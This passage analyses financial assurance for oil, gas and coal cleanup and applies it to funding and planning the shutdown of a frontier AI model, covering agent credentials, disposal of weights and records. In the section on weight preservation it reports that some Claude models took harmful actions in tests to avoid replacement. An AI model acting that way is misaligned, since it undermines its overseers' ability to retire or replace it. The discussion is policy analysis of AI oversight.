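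The best argument for the offshore proposal is that a company that sells a lease remains liable for the wells and platforms that stood on it at the time of the sale. Offshore liability is also "joint and several", so the government can make any one of the liable companies pay the whole cost. IPAA (2026), a submission by the Independent Petroleum Association of America and six allied groups, argues that this system has protected taxpayers, who have borne only a "minuscule" share of offshore closing costs since the 1940s.

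According to the submission, the major oil companies sold most of their shallow-water leases to smaller firms over roughly four decades. They could have accepted a lower price and made the buyers provide security for the cleanup, but many preferred the higher price and kept the risk. Making the buyers post security now would mainly protect the majors from a risk they chose to take. BOEM had justified the 2024 rule by pointing to about 30 offshore bankruptcies since 2009, but the associations note that the agency never put a dollar figure on the rule's benefits.

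These groups have an interest in lower security, but they are right that a bond from the current owner adds little protection for the public when a rich former owner is liable for the whole job. But the proposal covers far more than rich former owners. A credit rating of BB- would be enough, and the former owner would not have to set any money aside. Former owners are also not liable for wells drilled after they sold the lease. The offshore record is little reassurance about AI, because a company that trained its own model usually has no former owner to pay for shutting it down.

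### The cost of bonds to small operators

Onshore, the Bureau of Land Management (2026) argues that high bonds tie up capital that companies could use to produce oil and gas. It expects small operators to suffer most, because sureties often demand a lot of collateral from them or charge them high premiums. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, also stresses the burden on small operators and says the surety market did not solve the problem.

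Surety premiums give some idea of the burden. In Texas, according to Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, companies typically paid 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond amount a year, but those that sureties considered risky could pay more than 10 to 15 percent. At 2 percent, a $500,000 bond costs $10,000 a year. At 15 percent it costs $75,000. The cost per well depends on how many wells the company has:

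| Company | Yearly cost per well at 2% | Yearly cost per well at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wells | $1,429 | $10,714 |
| 100 wells | $100 | $750 |

Small operators therefore have a fair complaint about the 2024 minimums, including the one for lease bonds. The median lease bond covers a single well, so its holder must post $150,000 against an average cleanup cost of $71,000. But because the minimum ignores the number of wells, small operators post too much and large ones post too little. Cutting the minimum to $25,000 would help both, including the 100-well company whose $500,000 bond covered only 7 percent of the bill. A bond of $70,000 per well would treat them more evenly. The seven-well company would post $490,000, about what it posts now, and the one-well company would post less than half as much as it does now. The 100-well company would have to post $7m, and it might not find a surety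 willing to guarantee that much.

The BLM addresses the shortfall by reviewing bonds case by case. Under a policy introduced along with the higher minimums, staff must review every bond at least every five years, and sooner for riskier operators. They use a standard scoring system and give companies deadlines to correct a shortfall. An operator with more than half of its wells idle must post a bond for the full cost of cleanup. If a company refuses to increase its bond, the BLM can bar it from new federal leases.

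This improves on the system that left 82 percent of bonds at the minimum, but review depends heavily on timing. Suppose the company with 100 wells lets 51 go idle. The BLM can now demand a $7m bond, but only 49 wells are still bringing in money, which may make the company's surety reluctant to back it. A ban on new leases will not worry a company that has stopped drilling. The BLM concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up. A high minimum avoids the timing problem because the company must meet it before drilling.

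Five years between reviews would be far too long for an AI service. If its number of users doubled every year, it would have 32 times as many by the first review.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Small operators warn that bonds will drive them out of business, a claim that Texas has tested. The state introduced bonds in 1991 but let companies with a clean record pay a $100 annual fee instead, and companies chose the fee in 76 percent of licence renewals over the following decade. A 2001 law ended that option and required every company to post a bond. The amount was either $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

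Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects using the state's phased introduction of it. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first applied for a licence, often many years earlier, so it was unrelated to the company's finances or safety record in 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already had to post bonds with that of similar companies that did not yet have to. He also compared the share of companies that left the industry just before and just after the rule took effect.

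The requirement raised the share of companies leaving by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a background rate of about 10 percent. Boomhower, in *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, gives exit rates by size, for years that run from March to February:

| Size of company, by output | Left the industry in 2001 | Left the industry in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
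| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Among the smallest 80 percent of companies, output fell by about 5 percent once they had to post a bond. Licence renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no measurable effect, so the renewal itself is unlikely to have caused the drop.

Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In the year of the change, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest 60 percent of companies passed to another operator, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. Among their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. The production Texas lost came mainly from expensive wells, some of which may have done more harm than they were worth.

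Environmental damage fell as well. Companies that left the industry orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month before the change and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection and well-plugging rules fell by about 23 percent per lease. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on closures and output is stronger than the evidence on damage. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower compared the years before and after the law, so other changes in Texas at that time could have contributed to the results. He checked several of his results against Louisiana, which had not changed its rules. The effect on closures and the fall in the share of departing companies that orphaned wells were similar, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent, with a margin of error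 from roughly 5 to 97 percent.

So the small operators are right that bonds force some of them to close. Whether that is bad depends on which ones close. In Texas between 1990 and 2001, the smallest producers, which together produced 20 percent of output, were responsible for almost all the orphaned wells and 95 percent of the rule violations. Boomhower accepts that surety fees and collateral can also exclude some companies that would have operated responsibly.

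The study is less helpful on how large a bond should be. Most Texas companies went from no bond to a modest one, and the $25,000 blanket bond for up to ten wells equaled the old federal minimum. A supporter of the 2026 proposal could reasonably argue that small bonds already keep out the worst operators. Part of the effect probably came from the sureties' scrutiny, since a trusted company paid about $500 a year (2 percent) for a $25,000 bond and a risky one paid $3,750 (15 percent). But Texas required ten times the old federal minimum from its largest operators, and Boomhower's thesis suggests that other states would benefit from requiring at least as much as Texas, possibly more.

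Screening out bad operators does not fund cleanup when an ordinary operator fails. For a Texas company with 100 wells, even a $250,000 bond provides only $2,500 per well. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year of the pandemic, and that many abandoned wells followed.

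## How wells and mines end up with nobody to pay

Wells and mines often change owners before the last one abandons them. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, an article in the California Law Review, attributes much of the problem to timing. The law lets a company profit from damaging land today in exchange for a promise to repair it, but the repair may not be due for decades. By then the site earns little or nothing, and the company that promised to repair it may have sold it.

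### From a producing well to an orphan

Suppose an old well will earn another $20,000 before it runs dry and will then cost $50,000 to plug (invented figures, ignoring interest). The well is worth minus $30,000 to an owner that will pay for the plugging, but $20,000 to one that will be bankrupt by then. If the first owner sells it to the second for $5,000, the seller gains $35,000 and the buyer gains $15,000. Together they gain $50,000, which is the plugging cost that somebody else now has to pay.

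A buyer may purchase an old well in good faith, expecting gas prices to recover. But the financial incentives tend to move old wells to the companies least able to close them. Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) argue in *Too Liable To Regulate* that well-capitalised companies have sold their dirtiest sites to operators that cannot afford the cleanup. A Bloomberg News and NPR investigation, published in Insurance Journal as *The Tiny Insurance Company Standing Between Taxpayers and a Costly Coal Industry* (2022), found that big coal companies had often passed on their mining permits in the same way.

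The new owner then has good reason to keep the well open. Most states count a well as idle only after twelve straight months without production, as Macey and colleagues point out, so producing a little gas now and then is enough to postpone plugging. If the company can earn 10 percent on its money, delaying a $50,000 plugging job by a year is worth $5,000, and it comes out ahead even if it loses nearly that much running the well. If it also has a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt that year and never plugging the well, the delay is worth about $10,000.

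Coal companies use the legal status of their mines to postpone closure. In West Virginia, a company that wants to leave certain kinds of site inactive beyond the normal limit must post a bond for the full cleanup cost. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) found 61 permits past their limits, of which only five had a full bond. One permit had been inactive for 28 years. The state listed another 320 permits as "Active No Coal Removed", a status that no law or rule defines. The auditor asked whether companies were using it to avoid posting full bonds.

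Regulators can make it easier or harder for companies to postpone closing wells. From 1997, Alberta had a fairly effective programme to limit growth in the number of inactive wells, according to research that Schaaf and colleagues summarise. The province repealed it in 2000. Under its replacement, which encouraged companies to defer closure, the number of inactive wells rose sharply over the next two decades.

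When a well or mine operator runs out of cash, its creditors sell whatever still has value, and nobody buys the rest. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes an Ohio horse farm where a well drilled in 1983 was leaking methane by 2017. The driller was long defunct, and the state had plugged only 15 similar wells that fiscal year, with 20,000 on its waiting list. A charity and three high-school students raised money to plug the well, and work began in 2024.

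An AI developer could do much the same with an ageing model. It could sell the service to a company with few assets, which could keep the model running for a handful of users so that the service didn't count as closed.

### How many orphaned wells there are

Published totals range from about 140,000 to more than four million because they count different things.

| US wells | Number | What the figure covers |
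|---|---|---|
| Documented orphans, end of 2023 | 141,959 | Wells that 29 states have recorded as orphaned |
| Undocumented orphans | 250,000 to 740,000 | Rough estimates by the states |
| Abandoned wells | About 4.05 million | A modelled total that includes plugged wells and idle wells with solvent owners |
| Abandoned and unplugged wells | About 2.3 million | The unplugged part of the modelled total |

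The orphan counts come from a survey that the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, a body of state governments, reported in *Idle and Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2024). The modelled totals come from a 2021 study by Williams, Regehr and Kang, which the Ohio River Valley Institute's *Methodology for US Well Liability* (2024) uses in its calculations.

The number of documented orphaned wells rose by 54 percent in three years, mostly because states improved their records. About four-fifths of the increase came from Ohio, whose count rose from 972 to 21,508, and Oklahoma, whose count rose from 2,799 to 21,684. Most orphaned wells predate modern regulation, according to the National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The national count is therefore weak evidence about how well today's bonds work. But states are still adding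 wells to their lists, and Louisiana added more than 1,600 in 2025, over three times its usual number, according to the Lincoln Parish Journal's *Louisiana’s abandoned oil well crisis dwarfs Texas problem* (2026).

States paid an average of $41,955 to plug an orphaned well in 2023. At that price, plugging the documented orphaned wells would cost about $6bn, and plugging the undocumented ones would cost another $10bn to $31bn. The cost could be much higher, since Louisiana's auditor puts the average there at $113,000 per well. The Texas Tribune (2024) cites an estimate of up to $280bn by the research group Carbon Tracker, but that covers 2.6 million unplugged wells, many times the number of documented orphaned wells.

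Congress provided $4.677bn for orphaned wells in 2021. States had used this money to plug 10,257 wells by June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Even at the 2023 pace of 8,734 wells a year, much faster than in earlier years, states would need 16 years to plug the documented orphaned wells.

In Alberta, orphan wells make up only a tiny part of the potential cleanup cost. IOGCC's survey found 6,047 documented orphans in four Canadian provinces at the end of 2023, with no more than 3,268 in any one province. Two provinces reported an average plugging cost of C$91,196 a well. At that rate, plugging Alberta's orphans would cost less than C$300m, before any work to restore the land. Schaaf and colleagues report total oil and gas liabilities in the province of C$320bn, a 2018 estimate adjusted for inflation. Existing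 companies are still responsible for nearly all of that, so how much the public pays depends on how many of them fail.

### Diversified Energy

Macey and colleagues call a company "too liable to regulate" when its cleanup obligations are so large that regulators are afraid to enforce them. To study such companies, they compiled every state and federal law on coal reclamation and onshore well plugging. They also gathered two decades of bond and output records for most coal mines and onshore gas wells, and used open-records requests to get details of individual sites. They then examined two companies closely.

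Diversified Energy owned about 68,000 oil and gas wells, more than the next five producers combined. Its active wells produced the equivalent of 711 barrels of oil each on average, compared with 103,645 for the 25 largest US producers. About 23,000 of its wells, roughly a third, produced no gas from 2021 to 2023. Another 15,000 produced less than 1,000 cubic feet a year, too little to be worth running by conventional standards.

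To estimate the cost of closing all these wells, the researchers multiplied the number in each state by the average plugging cost there. The total was $3.3bn to $3.8bn. Diversified's revenue in 2023 was $1.05bn, and its market value was $1.14bn.

Diversified may still be able to pay, because its wells will close over many years and it may be able to plug them for less than the state averages. But at those averages, plugging just the 23,000 wells that had stopped producing would cost between $1.1bn and $1.3bn, which is more than the company's revenue for the year.

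In a 2021 agreement with Pennsylvania, Diversified committed to plugging 50 wells a year in the state. Macey and colleagues calculate that plugging its existing wells there would take about 740 years at that pace. The company could go faster, but the agreement doesn't require it to. If Diversified failed and nobody took over its wells, the number of documented orphan wells in the United States would rise by almost half.

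About a quarter of Diversified's wells came from major producers, including Chevron and EQT. Landowners have alleged in court that EQT sold Diversified wells that were no longer producing, knowing that it couldn't afford to plug them. Macey and colleagues suggest that Pennsylvania was lenient because its regulators doubted that Diversified could pay. This is an inference from the terms of the agreement, but regulators in West Virginia told a court they had a similar fear.

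### Indemnity National and ERP

The researchers' other case is Indemnity National, an insurer that backs about 70 percent of West Virginia's coal reclamation bonds. As larger insurers left the coal business, its premiums grew from $2.9m in 2013 to $105m in 2023. In 2022 it bonded 472 mines, but only 49 of them produced more than trivial amounts of coal. More than half of its bond liability was for mines that had produced nothing since 2015.

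One of Indemnity's customers was the coal company ERP Environmental Fund. *A Cautionary Tale Out of West Virginia*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how ERP acquired its mines. Patriot Coal went bankrupt in 2015 and sold its better West Virginia mines to another firm, leaving about 100 permits that few companies wanted. ERP's chief executive, who was not an experienced coal miner, planned to replant some of the land and sell the carbon credits together with coal. The state opposed the transfer at first but gave in because it had no good alternative. The state estimated that reclaiming the land would cost $230m. ERP posted $115m in surety bonds, almost all of them from Indemnity.

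ERP struggled from the start. The state sent it 160 notices of violation, then 118 orders to stop work over problems it had not fixed, and then 41 orders to explain why it should keep its permits. Regulators let ERP withdraw $1m from a cleanup account to keep reclamation going. In March 2020, ERP laid off its entire staff.

Harold Ward, who ran the state's mining division, asked a court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who would manage ERP's remaining assets and obligations. The state would normally have revoked ERP's permits and claimed its bonds, but Ward warned that revoking the permits could bankrupt ERP's main surety and "overwhelm" the state fund that pays for cleanup when bonds fall short.

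Indemnity had about $450m of coal bonds outstanding in West Virginia at the time, including ERP's. If the state had claimed $115m and Indemnity had collapsed, the other $335m or so of bonds, which covered other mines, could have become worthless too. The owners of those mines would have had to find a new surety quickly, while most insurers were leaving the market. Yet over the following year the state let Indemnity increase its West Virginia coal bonds to about $620m.

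David Wiley, chief executive of Indemnity's parent company, disputed that Indemnity had been in danger. He told Bloomberg and NPR that its reserves, the collateral it held from mine owners and its reinsurance (insurance that an insurer buys for itself) would have kept it in business. He also said the state's regulators were doing a good job but didn't necessarily understand his business.

The auditor's figures suggest that the margin was thin. Federal rules cap the size of a single bond at 10 percent of a surety's capital and surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities. The auditor lists Indemnity's cap as $7.25m, which implies capital and surplus of about $73m. The rest of the $115m would have had to come from the sources Wiley named. Indemnity reported low losses, at 8.9 percent of premiums in 2021, but a surety's losses will be low if regulators avoid claiming its bonds.

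The record is a little more complicated than Macey and colleagues' account, which says the state ultimately decided not to pursue payment from Indemnity at all. According to the auditor, ERP had forfeited several permits by 2021. Wiley said in 2022 that Indemnity had spent a significant amount on ERP's mines, though nothing close to $115m. It had reduced its exposure by 43 percent, partly by doing reclamation work but largely by transferring mines and their bonds to other companies. The main recipient was Blackhawk Mining, which had itself gone bankrupt in 2019. The Circuit Court of Kanawha County's *Order Regarding Motion of Special Receiver to Enforce Receivership Order* (2025) shows that the receivership was still before the court in September 2025.

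### Why regulators stop enforcing

A regulator that pushes a weak company into bankruptcy gets the cleanup bill immediately. If it waits, the bill may come years later, when someone else is in charge, or not at all if a stronger company buys the site. Waiting can therefore be sensible in any single case. In West Virginia, the transfers to Blackhawk did reduce the number of mines the receiver had to handle.

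But delay can leave more of the cleanup unfunded. The auditor reports that projected reclamation costs in West Virginia rose by 45 percent between 2013 and 2019, while the bonds stayed the same. Delay also removes the threat meant to make companies clean up. A company that knows the regulator won't revoke its permits can ignore violation notices, as ERP did. It can also buy more old wells or mines, and each purchase makes the regulator more worried about the company failing and less likely to enforce the rules.

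An AI regulator could face the same difficulty with a struggling developer whose model many hospitals use. A large fine or an order to stop might cut off the users the regulator was trying to protect. If a trust already held enough money to run the service while the hospitals switched to another, the regulator could act sooner. A guarantee from a surety that backed most of the industry would be much less useful, because the regulator might be afraid to claim it. The West Virginia auditor recommended limiting how much any one surety can underwrite, and an AI rule that accepted surety bonds would need a similar limit.

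### The Redwater decision

Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a more direct way of leaving wells to the public. Redwater Energy was an Alberta company with a total of 127 wells, pipelines and facilities, according to the law firm Siskinds' case summary, *Supreme Court of Canada Orders Trustee in Bankruptcy to Comply*. After Redwater failed, its bankruptcy trustee, Grant Thornton, wanted to sell the productive wells to repay the company's secured lenders, chiefly Alberta Treasury Branches, and disclaim the unproductive ones, giving up the estate's rights and duties in them. The industry-funded Orphan Well Association would then have had to plug them.

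Two Alberta courts sided with the trustee, but the Supreme Court reversed them five to two in January 2019. The trustee had relied partly on section 14.06(4) of the Bankruptcy and Insolvency Act. The majority held that this section concerns only a trustee's personal liability, according to Blakes' *Supreme Court of Canada Overturns Alberta Court of Appeal in Redwater Decision* (2019). The trustee doesn't have to pay for the cleanup with its own money, but it can't abandon the estate's obligations. The estate must therefore meet its closure duties even if secured lenders recover less (Goodmans, *Redwater Decision*).

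The table shows the effect on a hypothetical company that owes its bank $25m and has unproductive wells that will cost $30m to close. A buyer will pay $15m for its productive wells and take on the cost of closing them.

| | Trustee disclaims the bad wells | Redwater rule | Redwater rule, but the good wells fetch only $2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank receives | $15m | Nothing | Nothing |
| Estate pays towards closure | Nothing | $15m | $2m |
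| Closure cost left over | $30m | $15m | $28m |

Under the ruling, a failed company's money goes to cleanup before it goes to the bank, but little money will be left if the company's good wells are nearly dry when it fails. The ruling may do more good by leading banks to check a company's closure costs before they lend to it.

Companies may also be able to shed environmental duties through reverse vesting orders, in which a court lets a buyer take over a company's valuable assets and moves its unwanted debts into an empty shell. Canadian courts had not used the orders this way when Anna Lund spoke in October 2025, but Schaaf and colleagues report that she saw a real risk that they could.

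Macey and Salovaara find that U.S. bankruptcy judges treat a duty that can be turned into a sum of money like an ordinary contract, but effectively give priority to an injunction (a court order to do something). An AI wind-down rule would therefore probably be easier to enforce in bankruptcy if it required the developer to carry out the shutdown than if it only let the government bill the developer afterwards.

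### Comparing the remedies

Macey and colleagues conclude that full-cost bonding is the only reliable way to make companies pay for their own cleanup. Under full-cost bonding, the buyer in the earlier example would have to put up $50,000 in liquid assets before taking over the well. The well would then be worth minus $30,000 to the buyer too, so the seller would have to pay the buyer to take it.

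Full bonding is hard to impose on companies that already have too many old sites. Demanding $3.3bn from Diversified, which the market valued at about a third of that, could cause the collapse that regulators fear. Full bonding works best at the beginning, while the company still has profits ahead of it. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* proposes an "environmental earnout", in which part of a site's profits is held back until the repair is complete. This also has to start early. In the earlier example, holding back all of the well's remaining profit would still leave the plugging fund $30,000 short.

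Making former owners liable is cheaper, since nobody has to lock up money in advance. If the seller in the example had to plug the well whenever the buyer failed to, it would have a strong reason to choose a solvent buyer or demand security. The US government already holds former owners liable offshore. But the Sabin Center's *Enforcing Legacy Environmental Liabilities for Offshore Oil and Gas Infrastructure* notes that the offshore rules don't explicitly cover the parent companies of former owners. A parent could own its leases through a subsidiary, sell them and leave the subsidiary with no assets. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer liable after it sold a model to a financially weaker company, and would need to cover the developer's parent too.

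Fraudulent-transfer law lets a court undo a deal that a company made to cheat its creditors, or one in which a failing company received too little in return. If the buyer of a well goes bankrupt, its trustee could argue that the buyer paid $5,000 for a well worth minus $30,000. But the Bankruptcy Code covers only deals made within two years before the bankruptcy filing, and a buyer can easily keep a well producing a little gas for longer than that. Macey and colleagues add that intent is hard to prove and that lawyers dispute what counts as "reasonably equivalent value". Stronger transfer law might deter the most blatant sales, but it wouldn't provide regulators with money when a site needs work.

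An industry levy raises money for cleanup, including at sites whose owners disappeared long ago, but it is less suited to preventing new orphaned sites. West Virginia charges 27.9 cents on every ton of coal. In March 2021 its reclamation funds held about $190m, against projected costs of $497m over 20 years for existing permits. The income falls as mining declines, which is when more mines close. A flat levy also charges careful companies for the failures of careless ones, and it does nothing to discourage the well sale, because the two companies still gain $50,000 between them.

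If none of these reforms is politically or economically possible, Macey and colleagues suggest that the government finance some or all of the cleanup for companies that accept supervision and an orderly phase-out. Taxpayers would then pay for work the companies had already promised to do.

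## What a plan for shutting down a frontier model must contain

A coal regulator sets a bond by pricing the tasks in the company's reclamation plan, and an AI regulator would need a similar list of tasks for shutting down a model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early starting point. It offers a framework for restricting or withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. A developer can limit who uses the model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes. If those limits aren't enough, the developer can shut the model down by taking it off the market, cutting the power to its servers, destroying the model, or keeping it offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

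The framework assumes a working company with a security team on call. A company that has run out of money must take many of the same steps with fewer people, and its model may be working well. The table arranges the framework's tools into a 120-day closure schedule for such a company. The order and dates are illustrative.

| Day | Step | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept no new customers or applications | Caps on users and applications |
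| 1–14 | Give agents no new tasks, finish or undo current ones, and cancel their credentials | Limits on autonomy and tool use |
| 15–60 | Reduce ordinary use as customers move elsewhere | Caps on prompts |
| 61–120 | Serve only customers who cannot yet switch safely | A list of approved users |
| 120 | Close the last endpoint | Market removal and powering off |
| After 120 | Store, sell or destroy the weights, and keep the logs | Decommissioning |

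An endpoint is an address through which customers' software reaches the model. A popular model may have many, some run by cloud companies on the developer's behalf, so the plan has to list them all.

### Closing access and stopping agents

The company first stops accepting new customers, because it would have to move each of them later. A model is much easier to withdraw soon after release. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few products depended on either by then, and they expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more products rely on them.

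Agents need more care to shut down than chatbots. Suppose an agent has moved 6,000 of a customer's 10,000 invoices to a new accounting system. If the developer just turns off the model, the customer has two incomplete sets of books, and the agent's passwords still work. The developer should first stop new tasks, let each agent finish its job or return to the last safe point, and then cancel its access. If an agent is doing damage, the developer should cancel its access at once and deal with the unfinished work afterwards.

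A stolen password or access key will keep working after the developer deletes its own copy, until the system that issued it revokes it. Some systems let the developer request this automatically, but in others the customer has to do it by hand. Agents may also have left scripts on a customer's computers that run on a schedule without the model. The developer therefore needs an up-to-date record of what each agent can access and what it has set up, and must start keeping it long before getting into trouble.

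Agent functions can end weeks before the rest of the service. The 2023 framework includes limits that let a model answer questions but not carry out tasks. These limits would remove much of the risk while customers finish moving to other services.

### The staff who have to stay

A service with few users left can still be attacked. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company whose filters are failing under attack considers limiting the model to approved customers, but shuts it down completely because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. A company that keeps its model running for hospitals during the last weeks of a wind-down faces the same risk, so it must keep its security team after most of its customers leave.

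The company would need at least one person on duty around the clock to watch for attacks and misuse, which takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, allowing for holidays and illness. It would also need engineers on call to repair filters and servers. All these staff can easily find other jobs, and they have good reason to leave early if they doubt the company will pay them.

Financial firms also need to keep essential staff while they close. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined how some of the largest firms in several sectors had planned for closure, and its *Observations on wind-down planning* (2022) includes retention bonuses for these staff among the costs a firm should expect. US bankruptcy law sharply restricts such bonuses for directors and officers. An AI developer's plan should therefore reserve them mainly for engineers and security staff and draw the money from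 the wind-down fund rather than the bankruptcy estate.

### What happens to the weights

The weights may be the easiest asset in the estate to sell. A buyer gets the result of an expensive training run without taking on the seller's staff, leases or debts.

A sale is also dangerous because many of a hosted model's safeguards, such as output filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users, don't come with the weights. Training provides some protection, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. A careless or malicious buyer could probably retrain the model to produce them again.

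| Choice | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every copy | Nobody can steal or misuse the model later | Creditors lose the sale price, and investigators lose evidence |
| Store a copy securely | Investigators can rerun the model, and someone could restore the service | Somebody has to guard the copy and pay for its storage |
| Sell to a suitable buyer | Creditors get money, and users may keep the service | Fewer bidders qualify, and the buyer may fail too |

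The company can sell the weights and still leave a sealed copy with a custodian for investigators. Destruction is harder because it has to cover every copy, including backups and copies held by cloud companies or outside testers. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, but the company should keep a register of copies from the start to show where to look.

Suppose a bidder with poor security offers $200m for the weights, and the highest bidder with good security offers $150m (invented figures). A trustee working for the creditors will want the $200m. A rule requiring a secure buyer would cost the creditors $50m, and a lender with the weights as collateral would fight it. If the rule were already in place when the lender made the loan, it could have allowed for the lower price.

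Delay also reduces what a buyer will pay. Baker Donelson notes that models lose value rapidly as newer ones appear. If this model lost half its value in six months, a six-month safety review would cut the secure buyer's offer to $75m. The regulator could save time by approving a list of qualified buyers in advance.

### Legal limits on a sale

US bankruptcy law limits what a trustee can sell, mostly to protect people who hold rights in the assets. If the company built its model by adapting someone else's under a non-transferable licence, the buyer may get much less than it expected. If the law protects the weights at all, it usually does so as trade secrets, which requires the company to have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. A failing company that has cut its security staff may struggle to show that it did.

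Shutdown is harder if the developer has licensed its weights to somebody else. Under Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, a licensee of intellectual property can keep its rights even if the bankrupt company rejects the contract, as long as it keeps paying royalties. Those rights generally survive a sale. Baker Donelson thinks that a licence to weights protected as trade secrets would probably qualify. A cloud company with its own licensed copy might therefore be able to keep running a model that the developer had planned to shut down. To prevent this, the developer would have to include a right of recall in the original licence.

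Personal data has the most developed protection. A trustee may not sell it in breach of the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy unless a court appoints a privacy ombudsman and then approves the sale. A court followed this process in 2025, when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt and tried to sell the data of millions of customers. After state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, the court approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the company's founder and held that state privacy laws continued to apply.

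These rules would matter for an AI company's chat logs and training data, but they don't require the buyer of a dangerous model to be able to keep it safe. The US government can review many foreign purchases of American businesses on national-security grounds, but that review might not cover a sale of weights without the rest of the business, and it would not cover an American buyer with poor security. Following the precedent of the privacy ombudsman, a court could appoint an outsider to report on whether a proposed buyer can hold the weights securely.

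### Promises to preserve weights

At least one leading developer has promised to keep its old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on. Anthropic notes that some users prefer older models and that researchers can still learn from them. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement, and the company thinks a gentler retirement process might reduce this risk. It also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

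Anthropic promises to keep the weights for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", but doesn't explain what would happen to them afterwards. The company would survive a Chapter 11 reorganisation and could continue to keep its promise. In a liquidation, however, the minimum period would end just as the trustee took control of the weights. A public statement of this kind also probably gives nobody a right to enforce it against the estate.

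If a company has released 20 models and kept them all, a trustee would have 20 sets of weights to protect, including those of models retired years ago. Promising to preserve models is sensible for a healthy company, but a wind-down plan would also have to name a custodian, fund secure storage and specify who may use the models after the company is gone.

### Records for investigators

After a service closes, investigators may still need to find out what an agent did to a customer's systems or how a thief obtained the weights. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system. The organisation first defines what triggers the withdrawal, then freezes the "decision footprint", which includes archived outputs, decision logs, alerts, data snapshots and a timeline linking decisions to what people did about them. For agents, the record should also include which credentials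 each one used and what it changed.

These logs need to be stored separately from the assets for sale, because they contain personal information and a buyer might want to train on them or delete evidence of past faults. A failing company has little reason to preserve them, since storage costs money and the logs may support claims against it.

Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, to keep the system's technical documentation and certain other compliance records for ten years after it goes on the market. Each member state must decide how these documents will remain available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then. The article doesn't require the provider to set aside money for this.

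The ten years run from the launch. If a provider launches a system in 2028 and closes it in 2036, the duty lasts only two more years. The duty covers documents, not weights or activity logs. Article 19 separately requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. A frontier model is also not a high-risk system under the Act just because it is powerful. A general-purpose model developer based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years, but the bankruptcy clause in Article 18 doesn't cover those documents.

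### What a shutdown leaves behind

Turning off a model doesn't undo its effects on the organisations that used it. Frimpong calls these effects "AI debris" and sorts them into six kinds. The public may distrust the organisation, and there may be nobody responsible for repairs. Staff may have lost skills, records may contain the system's mistakes, and work routines may still be built around it. People the system harmed may still be waiting for a remedy.

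The evidence for this is uneven. One of Frimpong's examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. Frimpong suggests that such a tool could keep influencing how recruiters choose candidates after it is abandoned, but acknowledges this is an inference. No public evidence shows how Amazon's hiring changed after the tool was gone.

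The evidence for a Dutch case is much firmer. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning system to flag childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud. According to a parliamentary inquiry that Frimpong cites, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Officials' treatment of the families did much of the harm, so the case doesn't show how much the algorithm caused. Still, it is evidence that a remedy can take years even when the organisation responsible still exists and has government backing.

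Most of the problems a frontier model leaves behind will be in customers' organisations. The developer's plan can do little about lost skills or old habits there, but it can help with records. For example, if a bank used the model to sort loan applications, a log of which version handled each one would let the bank recheck the right files after someone found a fault in that version.

### Who takes charge when managers leave

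The coal company ERP laid off its whole staff before a court appointed someone to manage its mines. An AI developer's plan needs to name a successor who can take charge of the model before the staff leave. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance who may restrict or shut down a model, and set a chain of command in case the top decision-makers are unavailable. The successor also needs administrator access to the cloud accounts, the keys that unlock the weights, and authority to instruct the companies that host the model. At least two people should have these, because otherwise one resignation could stop the shutdown.

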